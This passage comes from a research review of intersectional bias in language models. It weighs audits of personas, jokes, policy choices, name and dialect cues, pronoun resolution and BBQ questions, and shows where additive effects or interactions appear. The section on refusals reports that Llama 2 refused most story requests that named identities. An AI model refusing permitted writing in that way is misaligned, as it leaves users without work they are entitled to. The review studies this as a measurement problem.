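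Pairs of gender identity and sexual orientation make up less than 2% of the tested pairs but a third of all flags on scale scores. Queer and heterosexual transgender personas each showed an interaction in all 13 open models, and queer men did in 12. Some other flags probably reflect contradictory descriptions. The researchers combined gender and orientation at random, so some personas are men described as lesbian, and the screen flagged that pair on individual items in 11 models.

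The combinations people usually mean when they discuss intersectionality are mostly missing from the list. The screen didn't flag Muslim women or Dalit women in any of the 13 open models. It flagged poor working-class women in four models on individual items and in one model on scale scores.

### Queer transgender personas

Models rated queer transgender personas as more extraverted, more agreeable and less anxious than the sum of the two labels' separate effects would predict. The higher extraversion was significant in all 13 open models and the lower anxiety in ten. These effects are small. In a typical model, the anxiety score was 0.28 points below the additive prediction on a scale from 0 to 21. This lower score counts as dilution relative to that prediction, but it doesn't show that the models rated these personas as less anxious than other people.

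The two labels may overlap in meaning. "Queer" can refer to gender identity as well as sexual orientation, so a model may count the shared part of "queer transgender person" only once. If each label raises anxiety on its own, the pair would then raise it by less than the sum of the two separate effects. Rahul and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Heterosexual transgender personas departed from the prediction in the opposite direction, with less extraversion and more anxiety than predicted. This is partly because the regression used for the screen makes the departures for all transgender personas average out to zero, so any departure among the queer ones must be offset by an opposite departure among the others.

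Suppose, using invented figures, that the only interaction in the data is an extra 12 points for queer transgender personas. With three genders, four orientations and equal numbers in each combination, the regression credits some of those points to "transgender" and some to "queer". It then reports these departures:

| Personas | Reported departure |
| --- | --- |
| Queer transgender people | +6 |
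| Queer men, queer women | −3 each |
| Transgender people of each other orientation | −2 each |
| The six remaining combinations | +1 each |

One interaction can therefore produce several flags. When the researchers added a separate term for queer transgender personas to the regression, the interaction for queer men remained significant in only four of the 12 models in which it was flagged. In the reverse test, the interaction for queer transgender personas remained significant in all 13 models in which it was flagged. The 3.0% figure therefore overstates how many separate interactions the screen found.

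### Changing two labels at a time

The researchers also applied the two-by-two design to individual personas, writing four versions of each that differ only in two labels. Any interaction within a set of four comes from those labels.

The researchers ran four of these contrasts. The last changes two labels by one step each, so they expected almost no interaction and used it as a baseline. Each size is a median over the 13 open models and combines the interactions on all the ratings into one distance.

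| Labels changed | Size of interaction | Models above the yardstick |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Man to transgender person, heterosexual to queer | 2.36 | 13 |
| Man to woman, heterosexual to queer | 0.68 | 5 |
| Brahmin to Dalit, rich to poor working class | 2.10 | 12 |
| Adult to senior citizen, middle to upper middle class | 0.47 | (yardstick) |

The first contrast confirms the result for queer transgender personas. Replacing "transgender person" with "woman" removes most of the interaction, as the overlap explanation predicts. The models still differ, however. Qwen2.5 3B rated queer transgender personas as less agreeable and more anxious than adding the separate effects would predict, unlike most of the other models.

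The caste and class result is new. The main audit had few personas for each pair of caste and class, and it flagged poor working-class Dalits in only two models. In the contrast, nine models rated this group as more conscientious than the separate effects of caste and class predict, and eight rated it as less extraverted than predicted. Depression ratings were higher than predicted in some models and lower in others. A model could rate the group's conscientiousness above the additive prediction and still rate it below that of rich Brahmins.

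The one caste and class interaction that the researchers examined closely was about as large as the strongest interaction they had found, which is a reason to be cautious about the low rate of flags in the main audit.

### How stable are the results?

Rahul and colleagues rewrote every prompt twice, keeping the identity labels but changing the scenes, questions and answer labels. Interactions between gender and orientation still appeared in most models, but their direction was much less stable. With the original wording, seven of the 12 models tested gave queer transgender personas lower anxiety than predicted. Five did so with the first rewording and one with the second. The anxiety finding is therefore largely specific to the original prompts.

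The researchers also ran five models on 5,000 new personas. About half of the flagged pairs were significant again, including nearly all of the main ones. The new sample was half the size of the original, so some real but weak interactions would not have reached significance again. In all 13 open models, the scene affected individual items more than any identity did, so a different set of scenes could plausibly produce a somewhat different list of pairs.

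Rounding may also account for some flags. When the researchers built additive data from five models' answers and rounded it to whole numbers, the screen flagged at least one pair in 18% to 100% of datasets, depending on the model and the measure. For the three main pairs, statistical models designed for ordered answers gave the same direction of effect.

### What the screen could have missed

A pair that the screen doesn't flag may still have an interaction. In simulated scale scores with five planted interactions, the screen detected 95% of interactions of one standard deviation, 52% of those half that size and 2% of those a fifth that size. For whole-number answers to individual items, it detected only 1% of interactions of half a standard deviation. The typical interaction for queer transgender personas was only 0.44 standard deviations on scale scores, so weaker ones could easily go undetected.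 The result for Dalit women is especially weak evidence that the separate effects simply add, because only about 100 of the personas are Dalit women.

The more basic limitation is that every persona has six labels. The "single" effect of "woman" is an average over women who are also labelled with an age, an orientation, a class, a religion and a caste. The audit can therefore show whether two labels interact when four others are present, but not what happens when a second identity is added to a prompt that names only one.

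Some evidence suggests that prompts naming many attributes work differently from prompts naming one or two. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* tested how well five open models predicted the ratings that people with given attributes would give to texts, using every combination of up to nine attributes. Agreement with the real ratings was usually best with no more than three attributes and fell when the prompt included all of them. The comparison somewhat favours small sets, because the study reports the best result for each size, and eight attributes form 28 pairs but only one full set. The study also measures agreement with people's ratings, not stereotyping. Still, if each label has less influence on a model when the list is long, both the separate effects and the interactions will look smaller than in a two-identity prompt.

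### Who tells the joke

Interactions may also be easier to find in a task where identity is almost the only information. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) gave two 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o, 100 jokes that mention no identity. Each prompt named the race and sex of the speaker and the listener, such as a White man telling the joke to a Black woman. The model judged whether the speaker's intent was benign, malicious or uncertain.

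Claude judged White speakers to be malicious 14.7 percentage points more often than Black speakers, and men 5.0 points more often than women. The race gap was 18.0 points among men and 11.3 among women, so the interaction was 6.7 points. In GPT-4o's judgments, the effects of race and gender were close to additive, but the study gives no figure for the interaction.

These numbers imply that, compared with Black women, Claude judged Black men malicious about 1.7 points more often, White women 11.3 points more often and White men 19.7 points more often. Adding the first two differences predicts 13.0 points for White men, so Claude judged them malicious 6.7 points more often than the separate effects predict. If White men are the reference group instead, the same 6.7 points mean that Claude judged Black women malicious more often than predicted, so the interaction doesn't show which of the four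 groups Claude treats as special.

The evidence for the interaction is also weak. Each speaker told 100 jokes to each of three kinds of listener. If those 300 judgments were independent, the standard error of the interaction could be as high as 5.8 points. The true error is probably smaller because every speaker told the same jokes, but Kim and colleagues don't publish a margin of error for the interaction.

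A second result reported as non-additive is that both models judged wealthy women joking to poor men more harshly than poor men joking to wealthy women, even though they generally judged women more mildly than men. Adding the separate effects of wealth and gender produces this reversal whenever wealth has the larger effect, as it did in both models, so the reversal isn't evidence of an interaction.

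### Who should benefit from a policy

The humour experiment with race and sex named both in every prompt, so it has no baseline for either identity alone. *Convergent Demographic Utility Hierarchies* (Sainath, 2026), a paper from a student workshop at the ACL conference on computational linguistics, includes these baselines. Three small open models chose which of two groups should receive a benefit such as better healthcare. The 15 groups were "people in general", men, women, four racial groups and the eight combinations of race and gender.

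From the choices, Sainath estimated a score $\mu$ for each group, defined so that the probability of choosing group $i$ over group $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and "people in general" has a score of zero. White men scored lowest in all three models. Black women scored highest in Qwen and Llama, while in Mistral "people in general" and Black people scored slightly higher.

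All 24 pairs (eight in each of the three models) scored above their additive predictions. In Qwen, "men" scored −2.53 and "White" −2.70, which predicts −5.23 for White men, but they scored −3.48. Sainath calls the pattern sub-additive and describes it as compression towards the centre. Compression fits the result for White men but not the one for Black women in the same model. Their predicted score was −0.06, but they scored 0.63, which is farther from zero and higher than the score for "women" or "Black" alone.

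Much of the pattern may come from the neutral baseline. "People in general" scored above most of the named groups, so the additive prediction counts this general drop twice, as it did for the base models' offensiveness ratings. The table therefore compares named groups with each other, using the published scores to calculate the gaps between women and men and between Black and White people. Where the prompt named two identities, the gap is an average over the pairs.

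| Model | Gender gap, no race named | Gender gap, race named | Race gap, no gender named | Race gap, gender named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.19 | 1.13 | 2.98 | 3.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.07 | 0.46 | 1.55 | 1.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.15 | 0.62 | 1.63 | 1.42 |

The race gap kept at least 86% of its size when the prompt also named a gender, while the gender gap shrank by about half when the prompt also named a race. The two effects therefore don't simply add, and race seems to partly dominate gender. This also explains why adding the separate gaps overestimates the difference between Black women and White men, by 26% to 40% depending on the model.

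Choosing Black women for a healthcare policy isn't necessarily a stereotype, since the choice could reasonably reflect a greater need for it. The study is useful here mainly because it has the complete set of prompts that the Indian audit lacks. Using those prompts, it found substantial interactions.

### How addition and dominance can both appear

The Indian audit found no detectable interaction for most pairs of identities. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* found that models imitating survey respondents mostly act on only one of two identities. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a model can ignore identities and still show no detectable interaction in the audit.

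Suppose that "woman" alone raises a model's anxiety rating by 3 points and "Muslim" alone raises it by 4, but religion has no effect when the prompt also names a gender. If each identity is also tested in its own prompt, the additive prediction for a Muslim woman is +7, the observed effect is +3, and the interaction is −4. In the Indian audit, every prompt names a gender, so religion would never have an effect, "woman" would always add 3 points, and the ratings would be perfectly additive.

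A model could also switch between identities. If it used only gender in half of its answers and only religion in the other half, the average effects would be 1.5 points for "woman", 2 for "Muslim" and 3.5 for both. The averages add up exactly even though no single answer used both identities. The audit would miss this switching because it averages over many personas and scenes. The survey study scored each pair separately on each question, so it could detect the switching.

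Addition and dominance also predict the same result when one identity has no effect on its own. Yan and colleagues found that conversational cues that the user was White did not significantly change the film recommendations of any of the five models, while cues that the user was Black changed them in all five. If the recommendations for a White woman match those for a woman, "White" may have added an effect of zero, or "woman" may have dominated.

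These explanations don't account for every additive result. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* named each identity alone in separate prompts, and the tuned models' offensiveness ratings for pairs were still nearly additive. With similar baselines, race weakened the effect of gender in the policy choices, whereas the simulated survey respondents' answers depended too little on race and too much on gender. The task therefore seems to affect both how much the identities interact and which one influences the output more.

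## Does the result depend on how the identities are worded and what the model is asked to do?

Two audits of the same model can reach opposite conclusions because they signal identity differently. Tonneau and colleagues tested three models on requests for health, salary and legal advice, signaling race and gender through labels, first names, earlier conversations and (for race) dialect. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues showed race gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. The count for gender was also eight. An audit that used only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the race gap 32.4% of the time and the gender gap 22.6% of the time.

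### Cues for the same group

For each request, the researchers measured how much adding a cue changed the answer. They then calculated how strongly these changes correlated between cues across the same requests. A correlation of 1 would mean that two cues are interchangeable.

| Comparison, for race | Average correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Two different lists of names for the same group | 0.99 |
| Two different collections of conversations for the same group | 0.92 |
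| Names and labels for the same group | 0.84 |
| Conversations and other cues for the same group | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other cues for the same group | 0.49 |
| Black and White users, same type of cue | 0.98 |

As the last row shows, the same type of cue changed the answers for Black and White users in very similar ways. Part of this similarity is probably because a label or a name adds a line to the prompt, and any added line may change the answers somewhat, whichever group it mentions.

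Cues also differ in strength. When the researchers asked the models to guess the user's race, Llama 3.1 and GPT-5.2 identified more than 99% of the users labelled as Black. When the cue was a name, Llama 3.1 identified 5% to 11% and GPT-5.2 9% to 36%, depending on the list of names. When the cue was earlier conversations, no model identified more than 2%. A study that adds a second identity through a name might therefore find little change because the model rarely picks up that identity, and this would look like dominance by the first.

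However, a cue can change the answers even when the model doesn't associate it with a group. OLMo 2 never predicted that a user writing in African American Vernacular English was Black, but dialect affected its advice more than it affected the other two models' advice.

When requests contained no cue, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 guessed that nearly all users were White, while GPT-5.2 usually answered "unknown". This supports the concern that some models treat "a woman" as a White woman, but doesn't prove it, because the models had instructions to make a best guess even from weak signals.

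### Which cues can name one identity?

To measure an interaction, a researcher has to be able to remove either identity from the prompt. Some cues don't allow this.

| Cue | With both identities | With only one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label | "a Black woman" | "a Black person" or "a woman" |
| Interview | one answer gives gender, another gives race | leave out one question and its answer |
| Title and surname | "Ms. Hernandez" | "Hernandez" signals ethnicity, but "Ms." needs a surname |
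| First name | "Tyrone" | none |
| Earlier conversation | a chat with a Black male user | none, because the user has both identities |
| Dialect | dialect plus a separate cue for gender | dialect alone signals race |

Averaging over men's and women's names gives an overall effect of race, but every prompt in that average still signals a gender. Tonneau and colleagues warn that their gender results may partly reflect interactions with race, because most of their gender cues came from people or names that also signaled a race, Black or White.

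Their labels avoid this problem, and the requests without a cue provide the neutral version. The main results combine all 23 label wordings into one "explicit" cue, so they don't show the interaction, but anyone could calculate it from the public data.

### Names and interviews in self-descriptions

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* compared ways of wording a two-identity prompt in free writing, combining three identity cues with three formats. The cues were labels ("a Hispanic woman"), structured descriptions ("a person of race/ethnicity 'Hispanic' and gender 'female'") and titles with surnames. The formats were a direct instruction ("You are..."), a third-person request ("Think of...") and an interview in which the persona has already answered questions about identity. Each of the five models wrote 100 responses to every version of the prompt for each of the 15 groups.

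In all five models, names and the interview format produced the fewest words distinctive of a group. The larger OLMo 2 model wrote 98.8% of its self-descriptions in a language other than English when given the prompt "Think of a Hispanic woman" and its equivalents for men and nonbinary people, but none when given surnames or the interview format.

Names may reduce stereotypes partly because they are weaker cues, or because they signal something other than the intended identity. The surnames for Black personas included Jeanbaptiste and Pierrelouis, and the models sometimes placed these people in France. One example was "Mr. Jeanbaptiste", a history enthusiast from Paris. In a separate test with survey questions, names did not bring the smaller OLMo 2 model's answers closer to real people's than labels did. Using the interview format with labels reduced the average distance from 0.14 to 0.12,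 which makes it less likely that interviews work only by hiding the identity.

The writing task mattered about as much as whether the prompt used labels or names. The researchers measured how unevenly distinctive words were spread across groups, using the standard deviation of the groups' counts of these words. Replacing labels with names lowered this figure by 3.2 to 11.4 words, depending on the model. Asking for a short social media biography instead of a self-description lowered it by 3.1 to 12.4 words. Length may explain much of the second difference, since more words can become statistically distinctive in a longer text.

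The study shows that wording changes how strongly stereotypes about a pair of identities appear. Because it had no one-identity prompts, it can't show whether wording changes the effect of adding the second identity.

### The order of the labels

The same study's two most successful approaches both put gender before race, while the other prompts put race first. "Ms." comes before "Hernandez", and the interview asks about gender before race. The study includes no reversed versions, so some of the benefit could come from the order.

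Evidence from other tasks is mixed. When models imitated survey respondents, reversing the order of the two features usually left the same one dominant. But when Reddy and colleagues tested small prompt edits, reordering the details changed the tone of Llama 3's responses more often than any other edit.

It is hard to test whether the order of the identities matters in English stories, because "a woman Black" is ungrammatical and "a woman who is Black" puts more emphasis on race. Pairs of adjectives are easier to reverse. In *We Don't Talk About That* (2024), Devinney, Björklund and Björklund kept the order fixed but recommended that future work compare "a white trans person" with "a trans white person".

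### When the model refuses to write

Devinney, Björklund and Björklund asked Llama 2, a chatbot model from 2023, for stories and other short texts about people, naming zero, one or two identities in each prompt. When the prompt said only "someone" or "a person", the model refused 3.9% of requests, and every request it refused was for an unflattering text, such as a story about a loser. It refused 55.4% of requests that named one or two identities, ranging from 9.8% for "a man" to 92.2% for "a white Christian".

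Devinney and colleagues describe the effects of combining identities as non-additive, and their comparisons support this. Llama 2 refused requests about "a white person" and "a Black person" at very similar rates. When the prompt also named a gender, it refused requests about white people noticeably more often than requests about Black people. If the effects of race and gender added up, the gap in refusal rates would have stayed close to zero.

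The gender with the lowest refusal rate also changed, from men when the prompt named only a gender to nonbinary people when it also named a race, a religion or whether the person was trans or cisgender. Because the order reversed, this interaction doesn't depend on the choice of scale. But the evidence is limited to one old model, with about 150 requests for each description and one response to each.

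Refusals also make it difficult to measure stereotypes in the texts that remain. Suppose a model receives 100 requests for each of two prompts (these figures are invented):

| | "a woman" | "a Black woman" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refused | 10 | 60 |
| Stories written | 90 | 40 |
| Stories with the stereotype | 18 | 4 |
| Rate among stories written | 20% | 10% |

If the researchers drop the refusals, the second identity seems to halve the stereotype, which is dilution compared with "a woman" alone. But the model may have refused exactly those requests that would have produced the stereotype. Let $r$ be the share of requests it refused and $s$ the rate among the stories it wrote. If it had answered every request, the rate would have been somewhere between

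$$(1-r)s \quad \text{and} \quad (1-r)s + r.$$

The possible range is 18% to 28% for "a woman" and 4% to 64% for "a Black woman", so the data are also compatible with strong amplification. Each range is as wide as the prompt's refusal rate. The range for an interaction is as wide as the ranges for all four prompts added together, so even moderate refusal rates can leave its sign unknown.

Newer models may refuse less often, but refusals can still affect the results. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* removed responses in which a model refused or described itself as an AI. These made up at most 2.4% of responses in three of its five models, but were more common in Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 8B. They were also generally more common with the interview format, one of the formats that seemed to reduce stereotypes. The removed responses can't explain the whole reduction, however, because it also appeared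 in the models that rarely refused.

The stories that Llama 2 did write suggest some reshaping. In the 25 that an automatic analysis linked most strongly to women, trans women tended to worry about harassment or acceptance, while other women worried about things like work presentations. The researchers also translated the prompts into Swedish for another model, GPT-SW3, and the results were closer to dominance. That model portrayed trans women in the same way as other women, and mentioning a race or religion didn't change the story. These are impressions from small samples, but they are based on actual stories and differ between two models given equivalent prompts.

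### Two changed words and one changed answer

Tasks with fixed answers avoid some of these problems because a program can score them without a judge. In *HINTER* (2025), Souani, Soremekun and colleagues tested models on film reviews and legal documents. Their program replaces one identity word in a text, then another, then both, and discards versions whose grammatical structure has changed. It counts a bias error when the model's answer to an altered text differs from its answer to the original.

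Changing two words altered the answer in 14.61% of tests. In 16.62% of those cases, neither change had altered the answer alone. These "hidden" cases make up about 2.4% of all two-word tests. Unlike most studies, this one includes both single changes and an unedited original, although the original often names an identity already, as in one example where "British" becomes "Pakistani".

A hidden case can occur without an interaction, because two effects that add up can each be too small to change the answer alone but large enough to change it together. The same can happen when questionnaire answers are rounded.

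The error rate also depends heavily on the number of possible answers. GPT-3.5 changed its answer in 7.1% of two-word tests when it had to call a film review positive or negative, and in 91.0% when it had to choose all the relevant topics for a European Union law from a list of 100. At that rate, almost any edit might change the answer, but the study did not test edits unrelated to identity.

The two identity words don't have to describe the same person. In one hidden case, "people" who make the world laugh became "trans women", and "British moviegoers" became "Pakistani moviegoers". GPT-3.5's answer changed, but this is no evidence of how it treats Pakistani trans women. The results are best read as a measure of how sensitive some older models were to two edits at once.

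### Confidence about who "she" is

Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Intersectional Bias in Large Language Models*, measured a model's confidence as well as its answer. Their benchmark, WinoIdentity, uses sentences such as "The physician saw the nurse and called her to do the CPR", followed by "The pronoun 'her' refers to the". The score is the probability that the next word is "nurse" minus the probability that it is "physician". The researchers add one of 25 identity markers, such as "disabled" or "White", before one or both of the occupations. Combining the markers with two pronouns gives 50 groups, and the benchmark has 245,700 prompts.

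Across five models, the largest gap in average score between groups within one type of identity was 0.40, for rich and poor men and women in Mistral. But adding any adjective, even a neutral one such as "relaxed", lowered the scores. The table shows average scores for sentences whose grammar makes the answer clear. The last row averages over four markers, including "able-bodied".

| Word added before the correct occupation | Llama 3, "he" | Llama 3, "she" | Mistral, "he" | Mistral, "she" |
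| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.845 | 0.780 | 0.778 | 0.600 |
| Neutral adjective | 0.502 | 0.450 | 0.467 | 0.305 |
| Disability marker | 0.260 | 0.249 | 0.282 | 0.201 |

In Llama 3, a neutral adjective caused a drop about 60% as large as the one a disability marker caused. Arif Khan and colleagues take the general drop as a sign that models rely more on memorised text than on reasoning. A simpler explanation may be that the model repeats the adjective. If the sentence mentions "the disabled nurse", a natural continuation of "refers to the" is "disabled nurse", so "nurse" becomes less likely as the very next word, even if the model identifies who "her" is with certainty.

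The other results fit this explanation. Averaged over markers, Llama 3's score on these sentences fell from 0.81 to 0.26, but its accuracy fell only from 97% to 94%. Adding the marker to the other occupation barely changed the score. Some of the gaps between groups may therefore reflect how readily a model repeats each adjective.

WinoIdentity has a gender-only baseline, but every sentence contains "he" or "she", so no version names only the other identity. The researchers report that models were least certain about doubly disadvantaged groups in jobs that don't fit the stereotype. For example, Mistral's score for a female mechanic was −0.065, compared with −0.11 if she was transgender and −0.24 if she was gay, which is amplification relative to gender alone. In the averages above, however, the gap between "he" and "she" shrank when the sentence also mentioned disability.

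### Questions about two people

Each question in the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) comes with a description of two people, and the model has to pick, for example, which of them was trying to buy drugs. In half the questions, the description doesn't include enough information to tell, so the correct answer is "unknown". In *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026) gave six models the questions that combine race with gender or with social class.

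When the text didn't contain the answer, five of the six models correctly chose "unknown" for at least 99% of the race-and-gender questions and 82% to 91% of the race-and-class questions. Llama 3 8B did so for only 24% of the race-and-gender questions and 46% of the race-and-class questions. When the text did contain the answer, all six models did better on race-and-class questions if the answer fitted a stereotype. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 was right on 80% of the questions whose answer fitted a stereotype and 67% of those whose answer went against one.

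For race and gender, Boufaied and colleagues report the reverse in five of the six models, but the figures behind this look wrong. In all six models, the bias score is identical to the accuracy on questions whose correct answer goes against a stereotype. GPT-4o has 0.98 for both. The bias score means that 99% of its definite answers followed the stereotype, while the accuracy means that nearly all its answers to these questions went against it. Both can be true only if these questions make up about 1% of the set. A copying error seems more likely, so the reversal needs checking.

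The study doesn't include a comparison with prompts that name only one identity. The researchers also removed every question in which the two people differed in only one attribute, such as two women of different races. Those questions still name two identities per person, but they would have shown whether differing in both attributes matters more than differing in one.

*Intersectional Bias in Japanese Large Language Models from a Contextualized Perspective* (Yanaka, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a small Japanese benchmark that begins with single identities and then adds others. It includes questions about a man and a woman in the humanities that do not give enough information to answer. One 70-billion-parameter model chose the woman when the text gave only their genders, the man when both were from the United States, and the woman again when both also earned five million yen. The benchmark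 has too few questions for each combination to test whether such switches are more than chance. The order of the answer options also varied at random, which could have caused some of the switches.

### From fixed answers to stories

Fixed answers make it easier to repeat a test and to separate the effect of an identity from noise. When Boufaied and colleagues asked each question in a sample 20 times, Gemma 3 gave its most common answer 99.65% of the time on average, compared with 73.38% for Llama 3. If Llama 3 changed a single answer after an identity was added, that would be very weak evidence that the identity had an effect.

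A model that always answers "unknown" to a fixed-answer question can still write stereotyped stories, because a story has no such safe option and the model must invent a job, a family and a personality. In ComFair, the effect of an added identity also differed between the fixed-answer and writing tasks. Fixed-answer tasks also can't reveal reshaping, because the model can't introduce a new theme.

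The dependence on cues is more likely to carry over to stories. Tonneau and colleagues allowed only yes-or-no answers or a single number, but they cite two other studies from 2026 that found the same dependence in open-ended text. In the Indian persona audit, rewording the scenes and questions changed the direction of some interactions, even though the identity labels stayed the same. A study of stories would therefore need several wordings of each of the four prompts to show that an interaction comes from the identities rather than from one phrasing.
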